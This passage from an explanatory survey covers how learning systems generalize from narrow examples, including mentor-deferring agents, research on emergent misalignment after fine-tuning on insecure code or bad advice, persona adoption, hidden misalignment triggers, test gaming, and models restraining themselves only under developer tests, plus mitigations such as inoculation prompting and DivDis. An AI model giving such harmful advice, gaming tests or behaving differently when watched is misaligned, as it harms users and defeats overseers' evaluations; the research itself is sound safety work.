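Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it, so this approach meets the requirement of the burrito problem. But β may have to be extremely high. If p is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. A long initial period in which only the mentor acts can lower the required β by raising the probability of both the true model and the grim one.

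Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it defers falls to zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one of them always gives more reward, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long any of this takes.

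The guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The agent's list includes the true world-model, much as a version space has to include the target.
- The models are complex enough to detect whether E has happened.
- The mentor can be trusted not to cause E.
- E has never happened before. After one poisoning, the theorem no longer protects against another.

The agent also requires far too much computation for any realistic list of models, so nobody can build it and it serves only as a description of ideal behaviour.

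Cohen and colleagues suggest the same pessimism for the learned distribution b. For each action, the system uses the lowest probability that any leading model of the trusted person assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 90% to the cook serving a certain burrito and 10% to discarding it, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The system then serves the burrito with probability 60%, discards it with probability 10%, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 30%. If the true model is among the leading ones, an action the cook would never take gets probability zero, and the system can't exploit it. This too is intractable so far. Using several trained networks as the leading models might be a step towards it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility.

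### Asking for help without a list of world-models

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use probabilities over world-models. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the chances at each step. A 99.9% chance at each step gives only a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. Most theories of learning from experience require only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which still allows a catastrophe.

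Their first result is discouraging. In general, a learner either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. The way out requires two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless, and what the mentor did in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one:

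loss of safety from copying the mentor's action ≤ L × distance between the situations

where L is a constant. An agent can then ask less and less often while its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, falls to zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model by reducing the problem to ordinary active learning, in which a learner chooses which labels to request.

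The assumption about similar situations is hard to satisfy for burritos. A trace of botulinum toxin barely changes a burrito's weight, appearance or chemical composition, but it makes copying the action "serve it" fatal. The assumption holds with a reasonable value of L only if the system's distance measure treats that trace as a large difference.

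## How neural networks generalize from narrow examples

The email assistant can tell whether one description is more general than another by comparing four slots. Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and they have nothing so easy to compare. A learner must be able to compare its hypotheses to compute S, but no known method can always check quickly whether one network accepts everything that another accepts. Trying every input is infeasible, because even at 20 by 20 pixels there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible black-and-white images.

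A large network can also fit the same examples in a vast number of ways, and training returns only one of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the inductive bias that selects it is implicit, because nobody designed the training algorithm to have it. Chance can also affect which one is selected. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes networks trained on data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers, the type behind current language models, learned different rules depending on their training settings and random starting point.

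### From insecure code to harmful advice

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A model that generalized minimally would learn the new behaviour on tasks like those in the examples and behave as before on all other tasks.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that the change can spread much further. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*. They didn't find it in models trained on secure code or on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

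The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The rules "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user whenever possible" both fit the training examples, and the first is narrower. The fine-tuned model followed neither rule, since it misbehaved on unrelated questions sometimes, rather than never or always. Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so a network's behavior can fall between a narrow rule and a broad one.

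Betley's group later found that harmless facts can also have broad effects if together they imply a persona. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, built tests on this idea with 90 to 102 biographical facts about each of six historical figures. The set for Adolf Hitler, for example, includes the fact that the speaker's dog is called Blondi. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, showed that such facts can have broad effects even without fine-tuning by putting them in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model started identifying as Hitler after about ten facts, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53.

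A cautious learner should arguably recognise Hitler. If its hypothesis language can describe people, "Hitler" may be the narrowest description that covers all the facts. The harm comes from adopting the rest of his character, which was not in any of the facts.

### Replications and counter-evidence

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and trained a copy of each open model on secure code as a control. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings. GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights.

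Misalignment seems to generalize more easily from bad advice than from bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on prompts outside those fields.

Domingues and colleagues provide the most careful controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers. They excluded test questions from the field each model was trained on, so that a model trained on bad medical advice couldn't score as broadly misaligned just by giving more of it. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the bad answers rather than from the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same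 overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage*, but they doubt that it is as easy to reverse as earlier work suggested. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Only 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did little damage. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, a difference that nobody intended the model to learn from. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.

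### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contains. Others focus on the intent the examples imply, or on properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods.

Some of the bias is present before fine-tuning begins. Wen and colleagues took copies of a model saved at different points in its original training and fine-tuned them all on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case where a different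 schedule produced a better-aligned model that fitted the examples equally well.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured narrowness directly. They taught two models four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or gaming the tests that check a program. Each model learned each behaviour under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request), which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Their measure of narrowness was

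narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that all contexts share a default persona. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" would change that persona and so affect every context, while training under an unusual prompt would change something more local.

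To test whether earlier training affects how narrowly a model generalizes, researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to game tests under that prompt. The narrowness of the learned behaviour fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. A designer therefore can't predict how far a behaviour will spread by looking only at the examples, because the model's earlier training also affects it.

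### Networks that generalize too little

The opposite failure is also common. Wen and colleagues gave models arithmetic questions whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that copies the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on such tests after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on standard tests stayed stable throughout.

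*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a small model to copy either the first or the last item in a sequence. All 100 training runs learned to handle new examples when the mix of the two tasks was imbalanced, but only 22 did when it was balanced. The other balanced runs kept improving on the training examples without getting better at new ones, much like a rote learner.

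Training can also leave a behaviour unchanged and alter only the situations in which a model shows it. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* considers a model that has learned several policies and can tell training tasks from real use. Further training may teach such a model only which policy to show during training. This is dangerous if the behaviour is restraint, because an assistant that learned to protect the bank's emails only in its developer's tests would still delete them from a real inbox.

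### Narrowing what fine-tuning teaches

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at regular intervals and looked for the last version with no significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps in one run, when it had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping early preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned.

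Changing the training settings in other ways may not help. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and tested them in others. Across models and settings, the rates followed roughly the same line:

probit(rate outside the field) ≈ α + β × probit(rate inside the field)

The probit converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β shows how strongly the behaviour spreads. Two common ways to restrain training are limiting updates to a small set of added weights (LoRA) and penalizing large weights. Neither changed the slope much. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

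Updating only certain layers of the network changed the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Suppose both lines give a 10% rate of unsafe advice outside the field when the rate inside is 50%. When the rate inside reaches 97.7%, the first line gives 49% and the second 29%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, which spread to other fields almost completely whichever layers they updated.

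Zhao and colleagues instead penalized the model during reinforcement learning for drifting from a reference persona. This cut how often the model gamed tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried. The model kept its gains in accuracy.

A model that gives few misaligned answers on standard tests can still give them in other contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned from the harmless recipes where not to misbehave, as it should from negative examples, but the misbehavior it learned was still much broader than poisoning fish dishes.

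Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations produced the same pattern. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in the format of a Python program. Fine-tuning afterwards on up to 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove this hidden misalignment either.

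In *inoculation prompting*, the trainer tells the model to misbehave while it learns from bad examples, then removes the instruction. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction could still trigger misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in other settings, the method made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

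In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction used in inoculation prompting with a removable set of weights that already produces the bad behaviour. They compared this method with four others in nine experiments. Each dataset taught one trait that should spread, such as answering in French, and one that should not, such as giving harmful advice. On average, the removable weights offered the best trade-offs between these two goals, but the results were too uncertain to show how large the improvement was. The removable weights also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting.

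A penalty for departing from the original model on unrelated text performed worst overall. Zhao and colleagues succeeded with a similar penalty. The results are consistent because Zhao and colleagues wanted to contain a behaviour, whereas Riché and colleagues also wanted a good trait to spread. Riché and colleagues argue that designers rarely want to limit all generalization, but the designer of an assistant that can delete things permanently may want such a limit.

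*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that separated harmless styles from harmful advice. The method suppressed misalignment while still letting styles such as German or Shakespearean English spread beyond the training context, but inoculation prompting worked better overall.

### Training several predictors to disagree

None of these methods shows which other hypotheses would have fitted the examples. Training several predictors and comparing their answers can reveal some of them, but predictors that start with the same bias may all learn the same shortcut.

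Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis to prevent this. It needs labelled examples and a set of unlabelled ones from the setting where the system will be used:

1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads, and require each head to fit the labelled examples.
2. At the same time, penalize the heads if their predictions on the unlabelled examples are statistically related.
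3. Ask for labels where the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The second step rewards statistical independence between the heads, which encourages them to use different features, such as the animal in one and the background in the other. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that always gives the opposite answer to another and so relies on the same feature.

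DivDis was tested on photographs in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. Every method trained two predictors. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|
| two networks trained in the ordinary way | 34.8% |
| the same, then choosing the better one with extra labels | 36.0% |
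| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary networks hardly helped, because both had learned to rely on the background. With four extra labels, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128.

### Several readings of a goal

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the radioactive burrito, co-wrote a paper that applies a similar idea to goals. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart and permanent unconsciousness went together. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The paper calls this breakdown *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

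The same thing happens to trained agents. In CoinRun, a platform game, agents learned to reach a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described a system that earns rewards for pictures of smiling people. Every smiling picture also has the word "happy" written on it, and every other picture has "sad". Once the system learns to change the words, a picture can be labelled "happy" without showing a smile. Armstrong wants the system to notice this and propose both "smiling" and "labelled happy" as candidate goals. Human feedback is one way to choose between them. Armstrong mentioned several others and said that nobody yet knew which would work best.

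Narrow examples can fit a very large number of interpretations. Armstrong's team used images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features that could determine the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts it, so there are hundreds. Unlabelled images narrow these down by showing which features don't always occur together. In an image of a zero above a one, for example, the two digits predict different labels, so the classification depends on which digit matters.

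Agreement among a few heads is weaker than unanimity in a version space, partly because a few heads can't represent hundreds of readings. In a version space, a single dissenting hypothesis is enough to stop a deletion. Suppose that 5% of all the networks that fit the user's labels would keep a certain email. If the assistant could draw ten of these networks at random, there would be a 60% chance that all ten would vote to delete it. The assistant would need to draw 104 networks to bring that chance below 1 in 200.

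Trained networks aren't random draws either. They share an architecture, data and a training method, so they can make the same mistake, as the two ordinary bird classifiers did. DivDis reduces this problem only for differences that appear in its unlabelled data. If no unlabelled burrito contains ricin, nothing in training makes the heads disagree about ricin. Requiring agreement is still worthwhile, because an assistant that deletes only what every head would delete never deletes more than it would by following any single head.

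Language models can write out different interpretations of a request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts a model to list up to five interpretations of an ambiguous question, each with its own answer. A user can check this list more easily than a network's weights, but it may still omit what the user meant.

### Language models that propose rules

A language model can also write an explicit rule for a program to check. Explicit rules can be compared and tested, which provides some of what a network lacks. In *ABD* (2026), models define the exceptions to a general rule, and a checker tests their definitions in small artificial worlds. One rule has the same structure as "every customer with an unpaid bill gets a reminder, unless the customer is an exception".

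In this case, nine models wrote definitions that made the rule true in all ten worlds they had seen. Seven of the definitions failed in at least one of five new worlds. Google's Gemini 3, for example, limited the exceptions to customers with exactly one unpaid bill. In three of the new worlds, the rule failed for customers with two or more.

One of the two definitions that always worked, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, counted every customer with an unpaid bill as an exception. It can't fail because it exempts everyone the rule applies to, so it is as safe and as uninformative as a learner that always answers "I don't know".

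The case was chosen because it contained both kinds of definition, so it doesn't show how often models fail. But a definition, like a FlashFill program, can fit every known case and still be wrong. A system of this kind would therefore also need to ask the user, as Socrates does, about cases where rules that fit the known examples disagree.
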